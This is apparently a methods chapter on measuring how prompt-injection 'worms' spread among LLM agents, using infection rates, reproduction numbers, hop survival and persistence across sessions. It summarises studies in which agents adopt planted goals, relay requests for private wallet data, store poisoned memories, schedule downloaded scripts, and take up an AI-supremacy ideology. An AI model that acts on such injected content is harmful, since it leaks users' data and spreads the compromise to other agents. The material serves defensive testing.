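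Real agents' responses to repeated exposures aren't quite independent. In the 30-agent simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna read six infected document versions and never took up the planted goal. Luna assistants took up the goal on 69% of exposures in the study's smaller simulations, so six independent refusals would have a probability of 0.31⁶, or about one in 1,100, and the Luna runs contained only 90 assistants. Some assistants are evidently harder to infect than others, or some wordings less effective, and a per-pair rate that assumes independence will be too high.

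Dividing the number of infections by the number of rounds gives the speed of spread. A round is one cycle in which every agent takes its turn, so this speed depends on how much the agents do per round.

Published figures mix these denominators. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) summarises two attacks whose success rates measure different events. In the Morris-II study, which used email assistants, about 20% of the messages generated in one configuration compromised a new assistant. In the AgentWorm study, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, where success required an agent to write the attack into its startup file, run it after a restart and pass it to another agent.

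### Encounter and conversion

The rate per read is the product of two other rates:

infection rate per read = encounter rate × conversion rate

The encounter rate is the share of reads by clean agents that land on infected content. The conversion rate is the share of those encounters after which the reader is infected. In the invented test, their product is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30.

A defender needs to know the encounter rate and the conversion rate separately because they respond to different measures. Encounters depend on which agents read whose work, how many agents share a file, and whether anything screens the file on the way. Conversion depends on the model, its standing instructions, and any check between reading a text and acting on it or storing it. A system with an encounter rate of 0.75 and a conversion rate of 0.40 also has a rate per read of 0.30, but its owner should look at the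 shared folders first, whereas in the invented test the agents reading the files are the weaker point.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured the encounter rate and the conversion rate on its 36 simulated workflows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the goal on every encounter, for a conversion rate of 1.00. The rate was 0.94 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.76 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Encounter rates were lower, from 0.18 to 0.55 depending on the model. The researchers conclude that exposure limits the spread, which is a fair description of where the attack mostly failed. But reducing exposure is not necessarily a better defense than reducing conversion, since halving either rate halves their product.

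The encounter rate also depends on the model. All four models ran the same workflows, with the same people asking them to read the same files, so the range from 0.18 to 0.55 reflects what the assistants wrote. Infected assistants reproduced the planted goal in 69% of the documents they produced. The rate was 83–86% for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about half that for Luna and Kimi. A model that resists the attack when reading therefore leaves fewer infected documents for others to find, so halving conversion early in an outbreak will usually prevent more than half of the infections.

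The same loss occurs in the invented test. Of the 30 infections, 14 occur in D, E and F, and each of those needed its own encounter. That leaves at most 26 encounters for B and C, which read A's work 40 times between them. So in at least 14 of those reads, the text did not contain the marker, even though the tester had seeded A. A tester who records only infections would wrongly attribute the lack of infection in those reads to resistance in B and C.

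Screening what an assistant is about to store is one way to lower conversion directly. The researchers tried an off-the-shelf classifier, which flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones. It also flagged all 24 memories containing legitimate instructions they had added, such as a user's request to confirm totals before ordering. When they instead asked the classifier whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, false alarms fell to 4 of 24, and it still caught every memory infected by the main attack text. With the original question, it missed four of five planted beliefs that came without any instruction. Such a filter would probably be better at stopping an assistant from spreading the attack than from believing it.

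### Rates per round in a mixing population

Some researchers follow a whole population of agents over time, as an epidemiologist would. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) was an early paper to show that injected text can copy itself between agents that message each other, and it included a simulated population. In Agent Smith, another early population experiment, a doctored image entered one agent's memory and spread as the agents chatted in pairs.

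Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, reran the Agent Smith attack in order to test a defence. Their population has 128 agents, four of them infected at the start. In each of 64 rounds the agents pair up at random, and one asks the other about an image from its own collection. The answering agent keeps a copy of the image. They report three rates:

- The current infection rate is the share of agents infected in a given round.
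- The cumulative infection rate is the share infected at least once by that round.
- The transmission rate, which they call the virus activation probability, is the chance that an infected agent passes the attack on in that round.

The current and cumulative infection rates can differ widely. Ma and colleagues also tested Cowpox, an earlier defence that spreads a competing "cure" image. Under one attack setting, 7% of agents were infected in round 24, but 87% had been infected at some point by then. If the attack makes an agent send a file to an outsider, the cumulative rate is the relevant one, because curing the agent later does not undo the leak.

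Testers who use the current rate should be careful with its printed formula, which adds one point for each harmful question and one for each harmful answer, then divides by the number of pairs. A fully infected population would therefore score 200%. The reported results must come from a different calculation, because one of them, 97.66%, is 125 out of 128 agents, and no whole number divided by 64 pairs produces it. Dividing by the number of agents gives the rate that the text describes.

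Ma and colleagues model the spread with one equation. If p is the infected share in one round, the share in the next is

p + ½ · c · p · (1 − p) − s · p

Here c is the chance that a clean agent becomes infected when it meets an infected one, and s is the chance that an infected agent recovers. The factor ½ fits the setup, where images pass only from the asking agent to the answering one. A clean agent's encounter rate is therefore p/2, which rises as the infection spreads, so testers should report the period over which they measured an encounter rate.

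If conversion is certain, no agent recovers and 4 of 128 agents start out infected, the equation predicts that 51% of agents will be infected after eight rounds. In the undefended runs on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, 47–55% were infected, so the attack spread about as fast as random pairing allows.

Under Ma and colleagues' equation, an infected share that starts small rises only to 1 − 2s/c whenever c is greater than 2s, although they state that it keeps rising. With c at 0.6 and s at 0.15, a small outbreak grows until half the agents are infected and then levels off.

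Experiments since 2024 have mostly moved away from pairing agents at random. Morris-II used 2,000 real messages from 20 Enron employees, and AgentWorm ran on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, an agent framework in public use. Under random pairing, the number of infected agents at first grows by up to half each round, but in the 30-agent simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where people exchanged files on a schedule, it grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps. A rate measured under random pairing will probably overestimate how fast an infection first spreads in a team with fixed roles.

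### The reproduction number

An outbreak's growth depends on both the infection rate per read and how many agents read each infected agent's work. The reproduction number R, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects directly, takes both into account. When R is above 1, each generation of infections is larger than the one before, and when it is below 1, chains tend to die out.

For a population of identical agents, Wu and colleagues give R = d × q, where d is the number of times an infected agent hands work to others before it recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the chance that each handoff infects the recipient. If R is below 1 in a large population, the expected outbreak size, counting the first agent, is 1/(1 − R). That is 2 agents at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9, so a system just under the threshold is not safe.

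In the invented test, A infects an average of 0.8 agents per run, or 16 over 20 runs. Those 16 hop-1 agents infect 9 more, an average of 0.56 each. All nine are infections of D, which lead to five infections among E and F, again an average of 0.56. These three groups add up to the 30 infections counted earlier. All three averages are below 1, yet the marker still spreads to an average of 1.5 of the other five agents per run. In a team of six, a chain can infect most of the agents it could reach before it dies out.

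The hop-1 figure also combines B, which can infect D, with C, which has no readers and can't infect anyone. All nine infections of D therefore came from B.

The 30-agent simulations show the same problem on a larger scale. Over the 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the top 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Timing explains some of this, because an assistant infected near the end has little time left to infect others. But among those infected by step 30, about 20 steps before the runs ended, 43% still infected no others and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others.

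For assistants infected in the first 15 steps, R was 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.6 for both GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6. Much of Kimi's lead comes from one assistant, which caused 19 of the 53 infections spread by its group of 25. The other 24 averaged about 1.4, close to the figures for the other models. For assistants infected in steps 16 to 30, R fell below 1 with every model, largely because fewer clean assistants remained. Anyone reporting R should therefore state which part of the outbreak it covers.

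Epidemiologists use a dispersion parameter, k, alongside the average, R, to describe how unevenly infections are spread across individuals. A small k means that a few individuals cause most of the infections. Under the usual model, the negative binomial distribution, the share of infected agents that infect nobody is (1 + R/k)^(−k). The pooled figures in the study were R = 1.66 and k = 0.79, which gives 41%. If every agent were equally well placed to infect others and only chance made the difference, the share would be e^(−1.66), or 19%. A tester who infects one ordinary agent and sees no spread may have picked one of the many that infect nobody.

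The findings suggest that defenders should screen the most widely read agents first, but this works less well for some models than for others. Transmission was uneven with Kimi, for which the researchers estimated k at 0.37, within the range they cite for SARS and COVID-19. They found no such unevenness with Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others and the top 20% caused 49% of transmissions.

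### When agents come in several kinds

A single R can fail to show that infection is passing back and forth between two kinds of agent. In Matsuoka's invented example with two classes, an infected agent infects fewer than one other agent in its own class on average, so an outbreak confined to either class would die out. But infections between the classes raise the overall growth factor to 1.092. Adding controls that isolate agents and limit what persists lowers it to 0.381.

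A separate set of invented numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a company has many assistants, each working for one person, and a few coordinators whose documents everybody reads.

| One infected… | infects this many assistants | infects this many coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| assistant | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| coordinator | 1.4 | 0.4 |

This is a reproduction matrix. Starting from one infected assistant, the next generation has on average 0.6 assistants and 0.25 coordinators, or 0.85 agents in total. The generation after that has 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.71 assistants and 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25 coordinators, or 0.96 in total. The next two generations total 1.05 and 1.16 agents. The outbreak shrinks in the first generation and then grows, so a tester who stopped after one hop would wrongly report that it was dying out.

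In the long run, each generation is larger than the last by a constant factor, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. For a two-by-two matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b and c off it, this is

½ · [ a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc) ]

With these numbers, the growth factor is ½ × (1.0 + √1.44) = 1.1. The off-diagonal entries appear only as a product, so setting either one to zero removes the effect of both. If the company stopped assistants from infecting coordinators, the 0.25 would become zero and the growth factor would fall to 0.6. Stopping all spread among assistants, which is the 0.6 entry, would only lower it to about 0.82. The smallest number in the table is therefore the best one to reduce, which an average over all agents would not show.

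Wu and colleagues show how to calculate each entry from measurable quantities. They multiply the rate at which one kind of agent hands work to another by the recipient's chance of adopting the compromise, then divide by the rate at which the sender recovers or is contained. Matsuoka's values are assumptions, and a tester who wants to measure them has to split the observed infections among four entries instead of one. With 30 infections in total, as in the six-agent test, some entries would have almost none.

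### The need for a baseline

An agent that does something harmful after reading an infected message might have done it anyway. To account for this, RogueHandoff-20, the benchmark of 20 half-finished jobs that Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, tests each model under three conditions. The agent gets a legitimate task, a direct malicious request, or the work record of a predecessor that had accepted the same malicious request. The records came from a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals, since natural failures of this kind are hard to collect on demand.

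| Model | Harm on ordinary task | Harm after direct request | Harm after inherited record | Scenarios where only the record led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 7 |

The last column counts scenarios in which the model did not carry out the direct request but did carry out the inherited one. The agents rarely cause this harm during ordinary tasks, so their usual behavior doesn't explain the 40–95% rates in the fourth column. Comparing those rates with the direct-request results shows how much of the harm the inherited record explains. Qwen has the highest rate after inheriting a record, but it did nearly as much harm when asked directly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is better evidence of contagion despite its lower rate in the fourth column, because it caused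 harm after inheriting the record in nine of the twelve scenarios it had not carried out on request.

The completeness of the record also mattered. When the researchers cut the records short, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm at any of three cut-off points. With the complete record, including the predecessor's pending action, its harm rate was 85%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all six harmful outcomes came from the 22 shortened records that contained a complete action, and none came from the 38 that broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. An agent that hands over a fully specified next step may therefore be more infectious than one that hands over notes. DeepSeek's zeros are not evidence of resistance, though, because the agent timed out in 22 of its 60 shortened runs and never resolved the task in the other 38.

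RogueHandoff-20 measures how often a single exposure to an unusually persuasive kind of message converts the recipient. It does not measure how often agents encounter such messages or whether the recipient would infect other agents. Each model also attempted each scenario only once per condition. Using 0.85 to calculate a reproduction number would assume that agents routinely pass each other fully planned, partly executed crimes.

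For a harmless marker, the baseline is usually close to zero, because an agent in the clean control will almost never write a run's reference code by accident. If testers count real misbehaviour instead, they should always report the infection rate next to the rate in the clean control.

### What changes the rate

The infection rate depends heavily on the host model, but also on the idea being spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash could adopt an ideology of AI supremacy, while those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Benign ideas spread much more widely. More capable models seemed less susceptible to the harmful ideas, although the researchers caution that the models differ in other ways.

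The infection rate can also depend on which company hosts the model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that when its attack was tuned on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same text spread inconsistently across providers, so the search had to continue for a text that worked on several. A tester should therefore use the same provider as the real system.

Papadopoulos and colleagues report that agents with no existing task or identity were more susceptible to infection than agents that had one. A test that seeds a marker among agents waiting for work will therefore probably overstate the infection rate for a busy team. A test on busy agents may understate the rate for a real system whose agents sit idle overnight while their mailboxes remain open.

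The easiest factor to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-propagating ideas made agents almost completely immune, but this result may not carry over to other attacks. In AgentWorm, according to Matsuoka's summary, even the most specific written caution reduced the attack's overall success rate only from 65% to 37%. The ideas in *Mind Viruses* spread by persuasion, which such a warning directly counters. AgentWorm's attack arrived as configuration changes, links and installable skills, which an agent can act on without being persuaded of anything. Running the agents in temporary sandboxes that could not write to the host's configuration stopped the full infection chain in every AgentWorm test, regardless of what the agents had read.

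## How many hops the compromise travels

An infection rate describes a single exposure, but several transmissions must succeed in a row for an attack on the agent that reads mail to reach the agent that pays invoices. Testers count these transmissions in hops. The seeded agent is hop 0, the agents it infects directly are hop 1, the agents they infect are hop 2, and so on.

### Depth, breadth and hop survival

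The deepest hop of a run is the highest hop number among its infected agents, and the breadth at a hop is the number of agents infected there. Hop survival, S(h), is the probability that a run's chain reaches at least hop h. Testers estimate it as the share of runs whose deepest hop is at least h.

In the invented six-agent test, the deepest hop the compromise reached was hop 0 in 6 of the 20 runs, hop 1 in 5 runs, hop 2 in 4 runs and hop 3 in 5 runs.

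| Hop | Agents infected there, over 20 runs | Runs that reached it | Observed hop survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |

"The marker travelled three hops" is accurate but leaves out two important facts about this test. In 30% of runs the marker never infected any agent beyond A, and three hops is the farthest it can travel in this system, because no agent reads E or F. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of runs. If a chain has a 5% chance of reaching some hop, a tester who does 20 runs has a 64% chance of seeing it happen at least once, and one who does 100 runs has a 99% chance, so the second tester is more likely to report a deeper maximum for the same system.

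*Share-Borne AI Virus* traced chains of up to eight assistants in its 30-agent simulations. The longest ran entirely on Kimi-K2.6, one of the two more resistant models in the study. Judged by the maximum alone, Kimi would look at least as dangerous as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took up the attack on every exposure. The study's summary of the same simulations gives Kimi a range of only five to seven hops, possibly because it doesn't count the first assistant. The study plants the attack in a document and numbers the first assistant to take it up as hop 1, while a tester who seeds an agent directly would number that agent hop 0. Hop 4 in the study therefore means three transmissions between assistants.

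A compromise can also spread to almost as many assistants while traveling fewer hops. When the researchers replaced the planted goals with security threats, 83% of GPT-OSS-120B assistants took up the goal, compared with 85% before, but the share of runs that reached hop 4 fell from 61% to 19%. They ran each workflow only once with the security threats, so the 19% is a rough estimate, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Presumably more of the assistants caught the goal from documents close to the original one.

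### Chains that the test cuts short

Of the 14 runs in which the marker spread beyond A, seven are censored because the chain reached agents that no other agent reads. Five of them stopped at hop 3, at E or F, and two stopped at hop 1, after the marker spread only to C. In the other seven runs, a clean agent could have caught the marker but did not. In three of these, B took it up and D did not, and in four, D took it up and neither E nor F did.

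Real tests can also end before the compromise stops spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* treats a run as censored if every assistant is infected at the end, or if the run ends within three time steps of the chain reaching its deepest hop. It uses three steps because 90% of observed hops followed the previous hop within that time.

To correct for censoring, they use the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which comes from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. It multiplies together the chances of getting past each hop:

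S(h) = S(1) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₕ₋₁/nₕ₋₁)

In this formula, nⱼ is the number of runs that reached at least hop j, and dⱼ is the number of those runs, excluding censored ones, whose chains stopped for good at hop j.

The invented test needs only two of these factors. S(1) stays at 14/20, or 0.70. Of the 14 runs that reached hop 1, three stopped there, so the first factor is 1 − 3/14 = 0.79 and the corrected S(2) is 0.55. Of the nine that reached hop 2, four stopped there, so the second factor is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56 and the corrected S(3) is 0.31. The observed values of S(2) and S(3) were 0.45 and 0.25.

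The observed figures measure how far the marker gets in this system, so 0.25 is the right figure for how often an attack on A reaches E or F today. The corrected figures estimate how far it would get in a larger system, in which C, E and F had readers much like the others. The corrected figure of 0.31 overstates the present risk because it includes estimated spread from C to agents that don't exist.

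If the chance of getting from one hop to the next is roughly constant, a single number can summarise the curve. This is the pass-on probability per hop, p. The researchers estimate it from the runs that reached at least hop 1, dividing the successful passes by all the passes that either succeeded or failed for good:

p = Σ(H − 1) / [ Σ(H − 1) + number of uncensored runs ]

H is the deepest hop a run reaches. In the invented test, the four runs that ended at hop 2 contribute one pass each and the five that ended at hop 3 contribute two each, for a total of 14 passes. Seven chains stopped for good, so p is 14/(14 + 7), or 0.67. Hop survival then follows S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹, and half the surviving chains stop every log(½)/log(p) hops, which is 1.7 here. In a longer system with similar links, about 14% of runs would reach hop 5.

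### Whether the censored chains resemble the rest

The Kaplan-Meier correction works only if the censored chains would have behaved like the others. There is reason to doubt this in the invented test, because B stayed clean in the two runs that ended at C, even though it also read A's work. Perhaps A wrote a weak version of the marker in those runs, in which case C would probably have passed on a weak version too.

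A tester can find out how much this matters by calculating S(3) for the two extreme cases. It stays at 0.25 if both chains would have died at C anyway, and rises to 7/20, or 0.35, if both would have gone on to hop 3. That range is narrow enough to be acceptable. A better check is to give C's output from those two runs to a fresh copy of D several times. If D takes up the marker about as often as it does from B's work, the assumption looks reasonable. If C's output doesn't contain the marker, those chains were already dead.

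The formula also tends to give high estimates. It keeps the two runs that ended at C in n₁ but not in d₁, which amounts to assuming that both got past hop 1. If both had, S(2) would be 11/20, which is exactly the corrected value of 0.55. A stricter count would leave those runs out of that step, since nobody observed whether they would have continued. Then 9 of 12 chains got past hop 1, S(2) is 0.53 and S(3) is 0.29. The formula for p already uses the stricter count. The gap is small here, but it can widen when most runs are censored. For GPT-OSS-120B, the study's Kaplan-Meier estimate at hop 7 is 0.73, while S(1) and p together give about 0.64. Some of that difference may arise because the researchers give each workflow equal weight in the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

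### Four models compared

The table gives the observed hop survival from the study's 36 workflows, and p with its 95% interval. The halving distances for the last two models follow from the formula.

| Model | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | S(4) | p | Hops over which half the chains die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.71 (0.63–0.77) | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 4 |
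| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) | about 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 (0.97–1.00) | about 34 |

In the observed columns, the two most susceptible models drop at hop 4, with GPT-OSS-120B falling from 0.88 to 0.61, but much of this drop comes from the size of the test. The smallest workflows have three people, so no chain in them can reach hop 4. After correcting for this limit, 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chains are still spreading at hop 7. The correction matters less for Luna and Kimi because their chains more often stopped before reaching the limit.

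The DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimate is uncertain because 65 of its 69 runs were censored, so its p of 0.98 is based on four chains that stopped. If eight had stopped, p would have fallen only to about 0.96, but the halving distance would have dropped from 34 hops to about 17. Neither distance is a forecast, since no workflow in the main experiment has more than 12 people. The data do support the conclusion that this model almost never ended a chain by itself.

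It also has two kinds of censored runs, which probably bias p in opposite directions. A run in which every assistant became infected was probably more infectious than average, so assuming that it would continue at the average rate is cautious. A run stopped by the time limit may just have been slow. A tester should report how many runs fall into each group.

The three-step window is probably too short as well, which would make p too low by counting waiting chains as dead. The researchers calculated the window from hops that happened before the run ended, which leaves out some of the slowest. They tried windows of two to four steps and p moved by at most 0.04, but that is a narrow range. In one 30-agent simulation, the infections descended from one starting document stopped spreading for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants. Those assistants had a turn only about once in ten steps,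 so delays there were bound to be longer. A tester should set the window based on how often the agents in the system read each other's work.

### Building the chain one hop at a time

A tester can avoid most censoring by simulating the chain with new clean agents at each hop, since a fixed team runs out of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call their version a virus chain. Each agent has its own sandbox, with a memory file and a "soul" file that the harness copies into its standing instructions. The researchers write the planted idea into one agent's soul file, and that agent then meets N clean agents in N separate conversations. A judge model decides from the files which of the N are now infected. The harness clears the infected agents' contexts and divides N new clean agents evenly among them for the next round of conversations. If N is ten and two agents are infected, each meets five new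 agents.

N stays the same at every hop because the infected population would otherwise grow too fast to simulate. If every infected agent had ten meetings of its own and half of those meetings spread the compromise, the tenth hop alone would take almost 20 million conversations, compared with ten when N is fixed at ten.

The share of the N newcomers that become infected estimates the infection rate per meeting at that hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues also call this rate p, but q is clearer because the rate applies to a single meeting and q is the symbol for the chance that one handoff infects the recipient. By their rule, an idea tends to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/q others, which is the same threshold as a reproduction number above 1.

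In their results for planted instructions to carry out some action, agents that had stored the instructions in their soul file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. By the rule, two meetings per agent are then enough for the infection to grow. Agents that had stored the instructions in some other file infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings, so they would need six. They usually failed because they never brought the subject up. Of the infected agents, 88% used the soul file. Averaged over four such instructions, the infection rate dipped at hop 2 and then stayed roughly level.

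A transmission rate that stays level over many hops doesn't necessarily mean the compromise will spread far. Suppose the rate q is 0.5 at every hop. With ten trials per hop, the simulated chain has a 99% chance of getting through ten hops, because it needs only one successful trial at each hop to continue. In a real network where each infected agent meets only one other, the chance of ten hops is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The method measures whether the idea stays infectious, but to estimate how far it spreads, the tester also needs the number of meetings from another source.

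The results for later hops are also less certain than they look. If only one newcomer catches the idea at hop 3, all ten trials at hop 4 start from that agent's version, so a lucky or clumsy wording affects them all. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that they calculated their error bars taking the previous hop as given, so the true variation at later hops is probably larger.

### What gets lost on the way

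A chain can continue while its content fades. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran ideology chains for up to ten hops, asked each agent questions designed to draw the ideology out, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. For some seeds (the planted texts), the score fell over the hops. One message that began as a call for AI rights lost its position on rights but kept a custom of treating the next agent as real. In another, a claim that machines reason better than people merged with the soul file's default advice to be resourceful and direct, and by the later hops the agent was offering to write monitoring scripts.

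The researchers give two causes for the loss of content. Agents tend not to overwrite their default soul file and instead blend the new idea into it, and each agent retells the message in its own words, usually making it milder. The seeds that kept their content tended to be the ones that required word-for-word copying.

A test over only a few hops will miss much of the loss of ideology along a chain. The researchers selected seeds on two-hop chains, partly for keeping the ideology intact, and many of the seeds that did well there lost it over longer chains.

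Testers should specify which content they are tracking when they count hops. In a hypothetical test that tracks a code specific to each run, an agent might instead end its work with a code it made up and ask the next reader to do the same. If the criterion is "anything that asks to be passed on", the chain continues. If it is "this run's code", the chain ends at the previous agent. The difference matters because an attacker who wants a supplier's bank details changed gains nothing if, by hop 4, the message only urges agents to keep tidy notes. Reporting a curve for each criterion takes little extra work, because both come from the same logs.

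An attack can stop spreading because assistants leave it out of what they write or because they change it in retelling. The attacker's server in *Share-Borne AI Virus* prevented most of both. In a separate test without the server, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, observed hop survival was 0.38, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05 over the first four hops. The attack was lost mostly because assistants left it out. Assistants that held it in memory omitted it from 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. The copies that did get through were largely intact, and 72–80% of them contained the spreading instruction word for word.

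A constant p describes this chain badly. The researchers estimate p at 0.73 (interval 0.60 to 0.85), but their corrected survival falls from 0.38 to 0.35 and then to 0.18. That means about 92% of chains got past hop 1, and only about half of those got past hop 2. Both shares are rough because only 23 runs infected anyone. If the long-run rate is closer to the lower share, projecting with 0.73 would exaggerate how far the attack travels.

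### How the layout changes the count

In the coding team that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, a single go-between limited the spread mainly at the second hop. After adopting the idea, the go-between had to persuade the other four agents, and it usually failed. In the fully connected team, the seeded agent did much of the persuading itself. A high infection rate there can consist almost entirely of first hops, so it is weak evidence that the idea can spread further. The researchers had also bred these ideas in the fully connected layout, where an idea could score well even if newly persuaded agents couldn't pass it on. The go-between layout might look less safe against an idea bred for it.

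Depth can be a misleading measure of how far a compromise spreads, because it depends on how the agents are connected. As an invented example, suppose each link passes the marker on with probability 0.6. If five agents each read only the seeded agent's work, an average of three become infected, and the compromise never travels more than one hop. If the same six agents form a line, each reading only the one before, an average of 1.4 become infected, but 8% of runs reach hop 5. The line is safer because it infects fewer agents on average, but it would look worse in a table of maximum depths.

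For the same reason, p measured in one system does not apply to another. It is the chance that at least one agent at the deepest hop infects a new agent, so it rises with the number of readers. If each reader has a 40% chance of being infected, p is 0.40 for an agent with one reader and 0.87 for an agent with four.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* compared nine measures of each workflow, including group size, the number of sharing partners and the longest route from the starting assistant, with the share of assistants infected. With the four models combined, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.07. Results varied by model, with GPT-OSS-120B spreading the attack further in better-connected groups and Luna spreading it less where people had more partners. The weak correlations seem to conflict with the findings above, but every group shared files over a random connected network in which the attack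 could reach everyone. No group was built around a single go-between, so the study offers little evidence about systems that depend on one. It also compared layouts by how widely the attack spread, not by how many hops it travelled.

A compromise can take more hops to reach an agent than the shortest path on the contact map. In the 30-agent simulations, 65–80% of assistants were by design within three hops of a starting assistant, but chains ran to hop 8 because the attack often took a roundabout route. Counting the actual hops requires tracing each infection to its source, so a wrong guess about one source shifts the count for every agent after it in the chain.

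### A test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) comes closest to giving a hop count from a working platform. It tested an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person and running on a model from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. The agents posted in forums, sent each other direct messages and traded in a marketplace, and they had built up weeks of history. The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, that asked it to hand over private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions.

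The attack reached all six agents in the test group. After six hops the message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. A hop counts only if it infects a clean agent, so the deepest hop was 5 and every later one was a reinfection. The loop also used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners. A hop count doesn't measure that cost.

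The researchers describe one successful chain and give no figures for repeated runs, so nobody can calculate hop survival from it. Each agent chose its own successor, yet the message visited all six agents without a repeat. That would happen only about 4% of the time if each agent chose at random among the other five. Perhaps the agents avoided those that had already received the message, or the researchers published the clearest of several attempts.

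In a later post, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) link to the same research and write that single malicious messages "propagated through 100+ agents". They repeat the twelve minutes and the 100 model calls, but in the original the platform had 100 agents and only six were reached, so six is the figure to cite.

Two other attacks on the platform would look quite different in a table of hops. In one, the researchers manipulated an agent into posting a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Because everyone could read the forum, an accusation could reach dozens of agents in a single hop. At least one of the 42 was objecting, so they can't all be counted as infections. In the other attack, the researchers asked an agent to pose as a new colleague's helper and report back on it.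 The agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request, and the target answered with its owner's medical schedule and emergency contact. A tester searching for the original wording would have lost track of the attack after one hop, even though it had reached the target.

Microsoft Research suggests limiting the number of hops a message may travel as one safeguard. A measured survival curve gives a rough estimate of how many infections such a limit would prevent. In the invented test, stopping every chain after hop 2 would have prevented 5 of the 30 infections, and stopping every chain after hop 1 would have prevented 14.

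Repeating a test on a live platform is hard because the agents remember the last one. After the researchers' attacks set off a discussion, one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. A second attempt would have met a population already warned by the first, so a shorter chain would not have proved that the first result was a fluke.

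## Whether the compromise survives a new session or a clean-up

A hop count covers only one run, but the compromise may last longer. Agents start their next session with an empty context, so an infected agent stays infected only if it reads the marker again. A tester needs to know which places can hold the marker, how often it comes back after a restart, and whether it comes back after someone tries to remove it.

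### Where a compromise can stay

| Place | How it comes back |
|---|---|
| Agent memory | The system loads it at the start of a session, or when a request seems related to it |
| Instruction files | The harness copies them into the agent's standing instructions every session |
| Shared documents | An agent opens one in the course of ordinary work |
| Scheduled tasks | The computer runs a command, or starts an agent, at a set time |
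| Other agents | An agent that is still infected sends a message or writes a file |

A compromise in an instruction file returns most reliably in a new session, because the harness loads the file whatever the task is. That may partly explain why, in the virus chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, planted instructions spread far more often from the soul file than from other files. The harness cleared each agent's context before that agent met the next one, so planted instructions had to survive one restart to spread.

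Scheduled tasks are easy to overlook. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one of the planted goals was for assistants to schedule a downloaded script to run on the computer. If an assistant did that, clearing its memory would not stop the script.

Traces of the compromise can also remain in the project files. In one transcript from Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent's final memory file listed four project files as "purged and aligned" with the planted ideology. The agent may not have changed those files, but a tester who restored only the memories would not find out.

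### Stored, retrieved, used and passed on

Tests of persistence often combine four outcomes into one success rate: whether the system stores the compromise, whether the agent retrieves it in a later session, whether it then changes what the agent does, and whether it spreads to another agent again.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured storage, retrieval and use separately. In their attack, a document leads an assistant to save an invented fact about its user, such as that the user wants all exported files uploaded to a certain address. They then tested planted memories in new conversations without the document. Half of the requests were on a related topic and half were not. The table shows their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, with 95% intervals of ±2.5 to ±9 points.

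| Model | Stored | Retrieved, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Used once retrieved, related request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 13% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 14% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 13% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 18% | 82% |
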